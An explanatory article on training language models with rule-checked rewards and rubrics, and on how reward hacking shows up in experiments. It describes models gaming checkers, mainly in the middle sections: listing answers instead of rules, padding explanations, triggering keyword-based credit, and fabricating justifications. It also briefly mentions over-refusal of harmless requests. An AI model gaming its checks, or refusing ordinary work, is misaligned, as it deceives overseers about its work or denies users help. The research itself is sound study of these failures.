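# Can rule-checked rewards safely train behaviors that have no ground-truth answer?

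## What is a rule-checked reward, and what is missing when there is no right answer?

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a procedure scores the result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. For a large language model, the action is a written reply to a prompt. A rule-checked reward is a score based on a stated rule, such as whether the reply contains a listed phrase, meets the items on a checklist, or resembles a reference answer. Rewards of this kind have worked well in mathematics and programming, where a program can confirm that an answer is correct. Developers now use similar scores to train models to refuse dangerous requests, be honest, and strike a suitable tone, but for much of this behavior no program can confirm that a reply is right.

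### How the training works

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and therefore to every possible reply. It learns most of what it knows by predicting a very large body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the training that follows into three stages: imitation of example conversations, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

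Researchers call the model being trained the policy. A checker is any automatic procedure that turns the policy's replies into rewards. In each training step, the policy writes several replies to the same prompt, which differ because it draws each word at random from its probabilities. The checker scores every reply, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make higher-scoring replies more probable and lower-scoring ones less so. This repeats over thousands of prompts. No one shows the model the reply it should have written, so training mostly strengthens what the policy already produces some of the time. Consistent with this, *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports that after reinforcement learning, a mathematics model's most common answer over many attempts was right more often, but its chance of producing at least one right answer in those attempts did not rise.

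The same work introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm behind many of the experiments on rule-checked rewards. GRPO compares each reply with the others in its group. In the simplest version, reply i in a group of G replies gets the advantage

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G) / G

which is its own reward minus the group's average. Suppose the policy writes four replies and the checker gives them 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25. The first reply has an advantage of +0.75 and the other three have −0.25 each, so the algorithm makes the first more likely and the rest somewhat less likely. If all four replies had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the prompt would teach the model nothing.

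The original formula also divides by the group's standard deviation, about 0.43 here, which gives advantages of roughly +1.73 and −0.58. Lambert describes a later variant that drops this division because it gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all replies succeed or nearly all fail.

The formula does not account for whether a reply deserved its reward. If the checker mistakenly gives its single 1 to a bad reply, training pushes the policy toward that reply as strongly as it would toward a good one. This error is called a false positive, and it trains the policy to produce more replies like the bad one.

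Most training runs also include a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the starting model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, one samples replies from the new policy, divides each reply's probability under the new policy by its probability under the starting model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. A KL divergence of zero means the two models behave identically.

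*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for a method in which a reply earns a fixed reward if a program verifies that it is correct, and nothing otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the tasks that suit it: mathematics, code with unit tests, formal proofs, games with a winner, and factual questions with an entry in a database. It argues that such a reward leaves no flawed reward model to exploit, and that the only remaining danger is a solution that passes the check without being correct. That is a real advantage, but a smaller one than it seems. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that a way of verifying answers does not determine what to reward or by how much, since a developer may also care about style, consistency or length, which are matters of taste even in a mathematics lesson.

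### Phrase matchers, rubrics and similarity scores

The crudest checker is the phrase matcher, which searches a reply for listed words or patterns. The constraint checks in *Tulu 3* are similar. A program confirms that the reply follows an instruction that can be tested mechanically. To reward refusal, a developer might give a reward of 1 whenever the reply contains "I can't help with that". This rule takes little compute and gives the same result every time. But it also gives the full reward to a reply that opens with those words and then supplies the dangerous instructions, and it gives no reward to a polite refusal worded differently.

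A rubric is a weighted list of criteria, each marked met or not met. A second language model, called the judge, usually does the marking. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a rubric built at OpenAI for refusals. Its criteria include whether the reply contains a short apology, states an inability to comply, or uses judgmental language about the user. With invented weights of +1, +2 and −2 for those three, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" scores 3. A reply that says it can't comply, doesn't apologize, and calls the request reprehensible scores 0, although both replies refuse.

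Splitting a judgment into small questions makes the judge's job easier. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls such criteria atomic, because the judge decides only whether each one is met, not how fully. A weak judge still often gets them wrong. Mu and colleagues tested grading models of different sizes on completions that the researchers had labeled by hand, and the smallest was right about 44% of the time and the largest about 94%.

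Similarity scores compare the reply with a reference answer written in advance. Older ones count shared words. If the reference is "I did not run the tests before I replied", the reply "I did run the tests before I replied" matches eight of its nine words but asserts the opposite. "No tests were executed prior to my answer" means the same as the reference but shares only one word with it. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, recounts that translation and summarization models trained with word-overlap scores as rewards produced clumsy text that scored well. Scores that compare meaning reduced the problem.

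All three differ from the learned preference model, which was the standard source of reward before them and is still widely used. To build one, developers show people pairs of replies, record which one each person prefers, and fit a model that gives every reply a score. The usual fitting rule, named after Bradley and Terry, sets the probability that a person prefers reply y to reply z at 1 / (1 + e^−(s(y) − s(z))), where s is the score. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when y scores one point higher.

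Nobody writes down what the score stands for, so it reflects whatever drove the annotators' choices, including habits the developer never wanted. In one experiment, Mu and colleagues found that some annotators favored replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is useless to people elsewhere. Correcting that can require collecting new data, whereas a developer who finds the same fault in a rubric can edit a line. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, say the main reasons for using rubrics include this kind of control and the ability to see why a reply got its score. But a reply earns nothing for a quality the rubric omits.

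In practice, rule-checked and learned rewards overlap. A judge is a learned model with its own blind spots, and the OpenAI group added its rule scores to a learned reward for helpfulness.

### How much ground truth each behavior has

Ground truth is a fact, independent of the checker, that determines whether a reply is right. Mathematics has ground truth, but the behaviors developers now want to train vary widely in how much of it they have.

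| Behavior | What could serve as ground truth | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A label that marks the prompt as harmful or harmless | Whether the label is right, and how to decline |
| Factual honesty | An answer key, for some questions | Questions without a key, and how much credit "I don't know" deserves |
| Honesty about one's own conduct | Occasionally a log of what the model did | Reasons, intentions, and anything the log omits |
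| Tone | None | Everything except the wishes of whoever sets the standard |

People disagree about which prompts are harmful, so a prompt's label is not a reliable answer key for refusal. *WildGuard* (2024) had three annotators judge each of 1,725 prompt-and-reply pairs and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.55 for whether the prompt was harmful and 0.72 for whether the reply was a refusal. People find it easier to recognize a refusal than to decide whether the request called for one, and a phrase matcher can only do the former.

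*Paved with True Intents* (2026) also reported 0.55 for harmful prompts, on a set chosen for being borderline. Most of the disagreement was between neighboring steps on a four-point scale. Automated labeling does not eliminate disagreement. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared language models as annotators on BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and found that pairs of models gave conflicting labels on 10 to 20% of the samples.

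Even an undisputed label on a prompt is a poor guide to whether the exchange that followed was harmful. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) labeled 42,000 exchanges and found only weak agreement between the label on the prompt and the label on the whole exchange, mostly because malicious prompts often drew safe replies. In an audit of 1,050 exchanges, two people and a judge gave the same verdict on 90%, but that figure makes the exchange labels look more reliable than they were, since one person marked 161 exchanges as harmful and the other marked 103.

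Mu and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the relevant stakeholders have already deliberated and settled which requests count as unsafe and what kind of response each deserves. A checker can then measure quite accurately whether a model follows that policy, but no reward measures whether the policy is good. A model can fail by answering unsafe requests, and also by over-refusing, which means declining requests it should have answered. Lambert gives the example of an early chat model that declined to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, where "kill" is the ordinary term for stopping a program.

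Factual honesty is easier to reward by rule, because a program can check an answer against a database when the database contains the correct one. But this checks correctness, and a lucky guess is correct without being honest. The database also doesn't determine how much reward an abstention ("I don't know") should get relative to a right or wrong answer. Somebody has to choose that number, and the choice determines when guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

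A model's reports about its own conduct are harder to check. If a coding model reports that it ran the tests, a log of its commands can confirm or refute that. If it explains why it chose one approach over another, there is usually no record to check the explanation against. Without such a record, a checker can reward replies that sound candid, but it can't measure whether they are.

Tone has no answer key. Lambert compares two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One tells the user to practice, sleep and stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges the stress before giving much the same advice. Many people would prefer the warmer reply and some would not, but neither is incorrect. A program can count apologies or exclamation marks, but someone has to decide how many a reply should have. Gehrmann observes that such judgments depend on the application and the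 policies that govern it, so a reward model built on them does not transfer well between organizations.

### When the reward rises and the quality does not

Where there is no ground truth, the reward stands in for something that nobody can measure directly. Researchers call such a stand-in a proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the first formal account of how a proxy can fail. Write J₁(π) for the average reward that policy π earns from the proxy and J₂(π) for what it earns from the true objective. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, with

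J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

so that a move from π to π′ looks like progress and is a loss. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, then cleaning the attic alone (proxy 1, true value 1) beats cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true value 2), and the reward is hackable. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom happens to be safe. As a rule of thumb, leaving things out does no harm so long as they matter less, taken together, than any single thing that stayed in. A rubric for tone is unlikely to meet that standard, since most of what makes a reply considerate will not be on the list.

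No proxy is safe over the set of all policies that choose their actions with some randomness, as language models do, unless it ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does or one of the two rewards is constant. Useful safe proxies do exist for finite sets of policies, under a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) has since corrected. The first result establishes that a harmful change of policy exists but leaves open whether training will find it, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative.

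*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a different test, which counts a trained policy as reward hacking when it does worse on the true objective than the policy it started from. By this test, a model that improves and then loses half its gains has not hacked its reward. Everyday usage is broader than either definition and applies "reward hacking" or "gaming" to any case where the measured reward rises while the intended quality stays flat or falls.

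The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller proxy models on its labels, and optimized policies against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. In their set-up, a KL penalty worked much like stopping early and did not improve the trade-off. They could not cleanly describe the role of data, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have since done in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. The achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the permitted KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of human comparisons, whichever is smaller. The permitted KL divergence should therefore grow only with that logarithm, so collecting ten times as much data adds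 just 2.3 to it.

Both experiments used learned proxies. A fixed list of phrases does not become more accurate with more data, so the developer of a phrase matcher has to rewrite the rule to make room for further optimization.

Three forms of gaming are most likely when the reward is a rule. The first is verbosity. Each extra sentence is another chance to satisfy a criterion, and it doesn't lower the score unless the rubric penalizes length. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classes verbosity among the exploits of surface features, the most common type in its survey.

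In template mimicry, the policy settles on a stock wording or layout that earns credit from the checker, then uses it whether or not it fits. Phrase matchers and word-overlap scores reward this most directly. The survey lists formatting exploits and memorized schemas, though it has no category called template mimicry. Lambert lists stock openings such as "Certainly!" as a common sign of over-optimization in early chat models.

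Fabricated justification is the most troubling of the three for honesty. A judge that sees only the reply can assess whether a reason is plausible, but often not whether it is true. Wang and colleagues note that a flawed proxy may give a valid proof and an invented argument the same score. If the policy can invent an argument more easily than it can find a correct one, training will not favor the correct one.

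Detecting any of this requires a second measure that played no part in training. For factual questions, the answer key is enough. For tone or candor, researchers usually use a stronger model, called a reference judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of these judges to tell whether the training judge or the rubric is at fault. The training judge is at fault when the panel applies the same rubric and rejects replies that the training judge credited. If judges that follow the rubric favor replies that equally strong judges without it rate worse overall, the problem is the rubric. This method can locate a failure fairly precisely, but it still relies on the opinion of other models as its final standard.

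## Do models game checkers even where a right answer exists?

When a reasoning task has a right answer, researchers can train a model against a flawed checker, score the same replies with an accurate one, and see whether the two scores diverge. Tone and candor have no such independent measure. Several groups ran this test in 2026. Their models gamed the checkers, but only when the checkers made some kinds of error, and the kind of error mattered more than how often it occurred.

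### Listing labels instead of finding the rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) tested models on puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, labels every train eastbound or westbound, and asks for a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A correct rule can take many forms, so the usual checker applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks whether it labels each one correctly, rather than comparing the rule with a reference answer.

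A bare list also passes that check. On one puzzle, GPT-5 mini stated that train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on up to train 9. On another, GPT-5 disguised its list as a rule, saying that a train is eastbound if it has this particular car, or that one, or the next. This rule can't classify a train that isn't in the puzzle.

To tell whether a model was gaming the checker or just couldn't solve the puzzle, the researchers scored each answer again after renaming the trains and cars but leaving their colors and other properties unchanged. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list that mentions train 0 fails. The researchers counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the first check and failed the second, because a model that merely gets the rule wrong will normally fail both.

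| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Hardest 250 puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2% |
| Ministral-3, three sizes | 0 | 2–7% |
| GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o | 0 | 1–2% |

Difficulty alone can't explain the shortcuts, because GPT-4o failed nearly all the hardest puzzles and never resorted to a list. Helff and colleagues attribute the behavior to RLVR, which the Ministral and GPT-4 models presumably lacked. Their table supports a weaker claim, because OLMo-3 also went through RLVR and took no shortcuts. Its successor, which trained for longer, took a few. Helff and colleagues also had to presume how OpenAI trained its models.

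Their training experiment is better evidence of cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one against the ordinary check and one against the renamed puzzles. In the first run, the ordinary and renamed scores rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept climbing while the renamed score leveled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points on a ten-point scale. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers only one small model and one type of puzzle, but the two runs differed only in the checker.

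### Seven ways to damage a checker

The checker in the train puzzles had one flaw. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduced seven flaws, one at a time, while an exact checker also scored every reply. The models had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an AI agent's action. Each case has ten features, including the tool, the user's role and the target domain. Only 124,416 cases are possible, so a program can work out exactly which features settled each decision.

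The true reward is high when a reply cites those features and no others. Apart from small deductions for a wrong verdict or excessive length, it is

2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the cited features that matter and R is the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the reply cites. (A reason is sufficient if its features fix the decision whatever the others are, and minimal if none of them can be dropped.) Suppose three features settle a decision and a reply cites eight, including those three. Then R is 1, P is 3/8, and the reward is about 0.55. A checker that asks only whether the cited features are sufficient would give this reply full marks.

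The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, scored 0.731 before reinforcement learning. The table gives its true reward on held-out cases after 150 steps. Where two figures appear, they come from runs with different random seeds.

| Checker | True reward | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | Improvement |
| Asks only whether the cited features are sufficient | 0.667, 0.639 | Padding |
| Counts relevant features, ignores irrelevant ones | 0.692 | Padding |
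| Checks only the allow-or-block verdict | 0.714 | Almost no learning signal |
| Misreads each feature at random, 5% of the time | 0.821 | Little harm |
| The same, 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | Loss |
| The same, 30% of the time | 0.641 | Loss |
| Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 | Little harm |
| Lacks one of the access rules | 0.875, 0.840 | No clear harm |
| Uses a language model to read off the cited features | 0.865 | No clear harm |

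The policy exploited the two checkers that ignored surplus features. With the sufficiency checker, it ended about 0.22 below the exactly trained policy and below its own starting point, even though the checker's score was 0.940 in the first of the two runs. It went from citing about five or six features per reply to about eight while its replies got shorter in words, so a length penalty would not have caught this padding.

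The verdict-only checker failed differently. Nearly every reply had the right verdict and earned the same reward, so the policy had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps, and its explanations drifted.

The harmless flaws changed the scores but mostly preserved the order of the replies, which is most of what GRPO-style training uses. The language model in the last row only had to identify which features a reply mentioned. Its good result comes from a single run and doesn't establish that a judge can be trusted to score tact or candor.

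Arunkumar and colleagues also measured each checker before training, by its selection error: the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. This was 0.208 for the sufficiency checker and 0.504, a coin flip, for the verdict-only one. The loss of true reward then roughly followed

loss ≈ β × s × u

where s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps in which the replies' rewards differed. The coefficient β was 1.81 for checkers that overrated replies and 0.77 for those that underrated them. On a second implementation both coefficients were much smaller (0.57 and 0.18), though overrating was still the costlier fault. The sufficiency checker did damage in all ten replication runs, and clearly so in seven. But the loss there was between 0.02 and 0.10, and the researchers could not explain why it had been over twice as large in the original runs.

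### Why random errors are usually cheaper

Suppose a checker accepts a wrong reply with probability a and rejects a right one with probability b, whatever the reply contains. A right reply then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The expected difference is

J = 1 − a − b

A checker's J is 1 minus the share of wrong replies it accepts and minus the share of right replies it rejects, so a perfect checker has J = 1. If a checker accepts 10% of wrong replies and rejects 20% of right ones, J is 0.7, and training still favors right replies but by a smaller margin. At J = 0 the reward contains no information about which replies are right, and below zero training favors wrong replies. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) find that random errors with a positive J mostly slow learning down.

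In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) make the best-known case for tolerating such errors. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short programs and sometimes inverted the test results for a whole group of replies. An inversion turns each advantage A into −A, so with inversion probability p, the expected advantage is (1 − 2p)A. At p = 0.2, the signal keeps 60% of its strength. The final score stayed within one point of the clean run's 89% at every inversion rate up to 20% and within about two points at 30%, then dropped substantially at 40%. The uncertainty is larger than those one- and two-point gaps, and at 20% the data are compatible with a loss of nearly three points.

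Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a prompt came up, which they say does not model a checker with persistent blind spots. When they replaced the tests with a judge that predicted whether each test would pass, the best score was 87% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70% with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 90% for the real tests. They did only one run with each judge, and the judges differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of error lowered the score. It does suggest that training that tolerates random errors won't necessarily tolerate a weak judge's errors.

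Random errors can also do more harm than their rate suggests. In the access-rule experiment, misreading 15% of features at random hurt the policy about as much as padding did. Because each case has ten features, that rate corrupts about 80% of replies. But the noisy checker's scores were low, so a developer would have noticed a problem, whereas the sufficiency checker's scores were nearly perfect. Models also differ in how much error they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a Qwen model learned well with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, while a Llama model collapsed at 30%.

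Unlike random flips, errors in the answer key stay the same every time a question appears. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced the correct answers in a mathematics dataset with wrong answers that a model had produced. Training on the wrong answers led to accuracy 9 points lower on MATH-500, a standard test of 500 problems, than training on the correct ones. Gupta and Joshi argue that this doesn't contradict the result on random flips, because a key built from a model's own mistakes rewards the mistakes that model tends to make.

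### When a policy can trigger the error

A policy can learn to trigger a checker's systematic errors, because they depend on the content of the reply, but it can't make random errors more likely. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Their checker was exact except that it also accepted any reply containing a chosen word.

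With "Certainly" as the word, accuracy rose and then stalled at 64%, compared with 86% under a clean checker. With "python", accuracy fell to under 1%. Both policies changed more of the reply than that one word. The "Certainly" policy opened with the word and then mostly did the sum correctly, while the "python" policy wrote code it could not run and made up the output.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. For a trigger t,

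C(t) = the average true advantage of the replies that contain t

C is positive when replies with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group. When a trigger is common and C is positive, training levels off because every reply soon earns the reward, and the policy has nothing left to learn from. If a common trigger has a negative C, the policy unlearns the task. Rare triggers with a negative C tended to disappear during training.

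A checker's error rate before training is a poor predictor of how well training will work. In one experiment, the checker accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer, and accuracy leveled off. When the researchers made it accept near misses on only one side, it accepted fewer wrong answers, but the policy ended up worse, probably because it learned to give answers that were too high or too low.

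False negatives did less damage. Even a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English only delayed learning. One model switched to Chinese. The other filled its replies with repeated English words, which made the language-identification program misclassify them.

### Persistent errors that nobody exploited

These experiments used planted errors, but *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied errors already present in MBPP, a public set of Python exercises. Each exercise comes with about three tests, which some wrong programs pass. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 per exercise. Zhang registered the main analysis in advance, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 exercises, using either the original tests or the MBPP+ tests as the reward.

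Training reward was 8.4 points higher with the original tests. On held-out exercises scored with the extra tests, the two versions of the model differed by only 0.2 points, and the analysis ruled out a gap larger than 0.75 points with 95% confidence. The original tests still passed some wrong code. Zhang audited all 2,821 replies that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found wrong code in about 48% of them. Most of the rest failed because of problems with the extra tests or how they were run.

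The false positives were systematic, yet their share of the rewarded replies did not grow during training. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and these continued to earn reward because the tests were leaky. A likely reason their share did not grow is that the errors had no shared trigger. Citing extra features earns reward in every access-rule case, and a keyword earns it on every sum, but a wrong program that happens to pass three tests is useless on the next exercise. Zhang found similar patterns in two other small models and makes no claim about larger models or much longer runs.

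### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that developers cannot detect gaming as it happens from the checker's verdicts alone. Let p be the share of replies that the checker accepts and q the share of accepted replies that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a correct reply, the share of correct replies is p(1 − q). Suppose p rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while q rises from 0.3 to 0.6. Reward increases by half, but the share of correct replies falls from 0.42 to 0.36.

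The training record shows which replies the checker accepted, but not which were right. A run in which every accepted reply is right and a run in which many are wrong can produce identical records, including the same rewards and the same changes to the model's parameters. No monitor that uses only the record can distinguish the two runs, and no correction based on it can be guaranteed to remove wrong replies without also removing right ones.

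The researchers illustrated this with a small model that had to replace digits according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint that was right in those two places and wrong elsewhere. By the end of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of replies, but only 2.2% of replies were correct. When the researchers also gave the algorithm the true verdict on a random quarter of the accepted replies, 95.2% were correct. They had first trained the model on a set of examples in which 30% copied the hint, so the experiment shows how far gaming can go but not how often it would start by itself. In their simpler simulations, the outcome depended on the share of accepted replies that were wrong at the start. At 10%, correctness improved throughout; at 30%, it rose and then fell; and at 50%, it fell from the beginning.

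### Gains from rewards that carry no information

In the cases so far, the reward rose but quality didn't. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found a case where the quality measure itself rose for the wrong reason. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math model, with several rewards and tested it on MATH-500, where it scored 49.4% before training.

| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
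| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Agreement with a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Coin flip | 21.4 |
| Answer placed in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

A random reward carries no information about which answers are correct, so Shao and colleagues propose that training brought out a habit the model already had. Before training, the model wrote Python code for 65% of the problems. It could not run the code, but it was right far more often with code than without. After training with any of the uninformative rewards, it wrote code about 90% of the time or more. Llama and OLMo models lacked a useful habit of this kind, and the same rewards mostly left their performance flat or made it worse.

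The researchers attribute the effect of coin-flip rewards to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can change a word's probability. With a limit of 20% either way, a word that already has a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, but it can fall to the lower one. Below the lower limit, the algorithm ignores further penalties but still counts rewards. Random rewards therefore raise the probability of already likely words on average, and the model does more of what it usually does. When the researchers switched clipping off, the steady gain disappeared.

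Other groups dispute this explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points to contamination. According to Gupta and Joshi, it found that the Qwen model could complete 55% of MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, compared with 4% for a Llama model. They also report that *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) considers the clipping effect too small to explain the gains and finds gains outside the Qwen family. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in the original experiment were correct. With those removed, training on wrong answers did about as well as rewarding any boxed answer. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended, the uninformative rewards added at most 4.5 points, and rewarding correct answers did clearly better.

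Whichever explanation is right, a higher test score after training does not establish that the model learned anything from the reward. A developer needs a comparison run with a random reward, and preferably a second model family. Shao and colleagues used a phrase matcher that rewarded replies for containing the word "python", and the accuracy of the Qwen mathematics models went up. But rewarding the same word ruined the models that Egashira and colleagues trained on sums.

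### What carries over when there is no answer key

A phrase matcher for refusals has the properties that made keywords exploitable. One short sentence triggers the reward on every prompt, and chat models already produce such sentences, so a model would quickly learn to trigger the reward in training. If replies that open with "I can't help with that" usually withhold the dangerous material, refusal quality will probably plateau once every refusal contains the phrase. If the phrase often comes before a harmful answer, the policy could get worse. Computing the conditional advantage would show which case applies, but that requires the true reward, which careful labeling can only approximate.

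Padding is also a problem with rubrics, as the tests covered next show. The checker that grades only the verdict matters for honesty because its reward for correct answers doesn't depend on the reasons the model gives.

A judge with high overall accuracy can still be gamed. The best grading model in the OpenAI refusal work agreed with human labels about 94% of the time, but that figure doesn't show whether the remaining errors are scattered or share a feature that the policy can reproduce, such as a confident manner. Scattered errors will mostly slow training down, but if the errors share such a feature, training will select for it.

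Every experiment in this section exposed gaming by using renamed trains, a hundred extra tests, or a program that computes the exact reasons. Tone has no equivalent of these. Moya and colleagues proved that better logging can't substitute for them, so the missing information has to come from outside the checker. For tone, it can come only from people's judgments, so an audit is no more reliable than their agreement with one another.

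## What do models learn when a rubric is the reward?

Developers increasingly use rubrics where no answer key exists. Shan and Shao note that DeepSeek reports using rubric-guided data to train DeepSeek-V4 on tasks that are hard to verify, and that the GLM-5 team defines criteria such as expressiveness and coherence for its chat and role-play data. Models trained this way learn to satisfy more of the criteria. In medicine and science, where researchers have studied them most closely, they also learned to write much longer answers with more false claims. Strong judges who did not see the rubric often preferred the original model.

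### How a rubric becomes a number

A formula combines the judge's marks into one reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI published in May 2026, uses

R = (I + A) / W

where I is the total weight of the desired features that the reply includes, A is the total weight of the faults that it avoids, and W is the weight of all the criteria together.

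Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, nine for things to include and one for a fault to avoid, such as a false claim. A padded reply that includes seven of the things but commits the fault scores 7/10 = 0.7. A short reply that includes four and avoids the fault scores (4 + 1)/10 = 0.5. If these were the only two replies in a GRPO group, their advantages would be +0.1 and −0.1, and training would make the padded reply more likely. The short reply would score higher only if avoiding the fault weighed more than three of the other criteria combined.

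### The case for rubrics

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts. For each prompt, a stronger model wrote a rubric based on a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini used the rubric to judge replies. In the comparison runs, GPT-4o-mini rated replies from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Models trained with the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher (in relative terms) than those in the comparison runs on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. They scored up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

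The smaller gain, on GPQA-Diamond, is more convincing because that benchmark has an answer key, so a lenient judge can't inflate the score. On HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini was both the training judge and the evaluator, so some of the gain may be credit that a better judge would not give. The rubric method's advantage was also smaller when the comparison judge could see a reference answer. In a test on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the rubric method scored 35.9% and the policy trained with that judge scored 31.7%.

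Gunjal and colleagues included "pitfall" criteria for common mistakes, but the policy scored 37.2% with or without them. They suggest that it is hard for a model writing a rubric to predict what another model will get wrong. Another problem is that even a pitfall criterion can reward the policy for saying more. In one of their sample rubrics, for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient, six things the answer should include have a total weight of 22. The only pitfall, which has a weight of 1, is failing to mention the risk of overcorrection.

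*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tested rubrics as a reward for training a model to follow instructions. A large model wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 user requests and scored replies against it, and small programs helped score the items that code can verify. The trained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, improved on all five benchmarks. On FollowBench, the share of replies that met every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3%. Training on scores from two leading learned reward models instead improved some benchmarks and worsened others.

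This is a favorable setting for a rubric. The criteria come from the user's request ("Is the generated text in Spanish?"), so many of them nearly have a ground truth. The researchers also used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy to favor the better of two replies that the starting model already wrote. The policy doesn't generate new replies for the judge during training, which probably gives it fewer chances to find exploits. Even so, in early experiments, the models sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers then required, in every checklist, that the reply address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material.

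### A weak judge and a strong one

The Scale AI study, which shares three authors with *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested whether such gains hold up under better judges. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, using model-written rubrics from a public collection called RubricHub. In each domain, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same.

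Three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same replies. The researchers compared their verdicts with the training judge's every 25 training steps and calculated an exploitation rate:

E = (weight of new credits that all three reference judges reject) / (weight of all new credits)

A new credit is a criterion that the training judge marks as met at the current checkpoint but not at the previous one. The rate therefore measures what share of the policy's new credits are undeserved.

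| Domain and training judge | Mistaken credits before training, as a share of all verdicts | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

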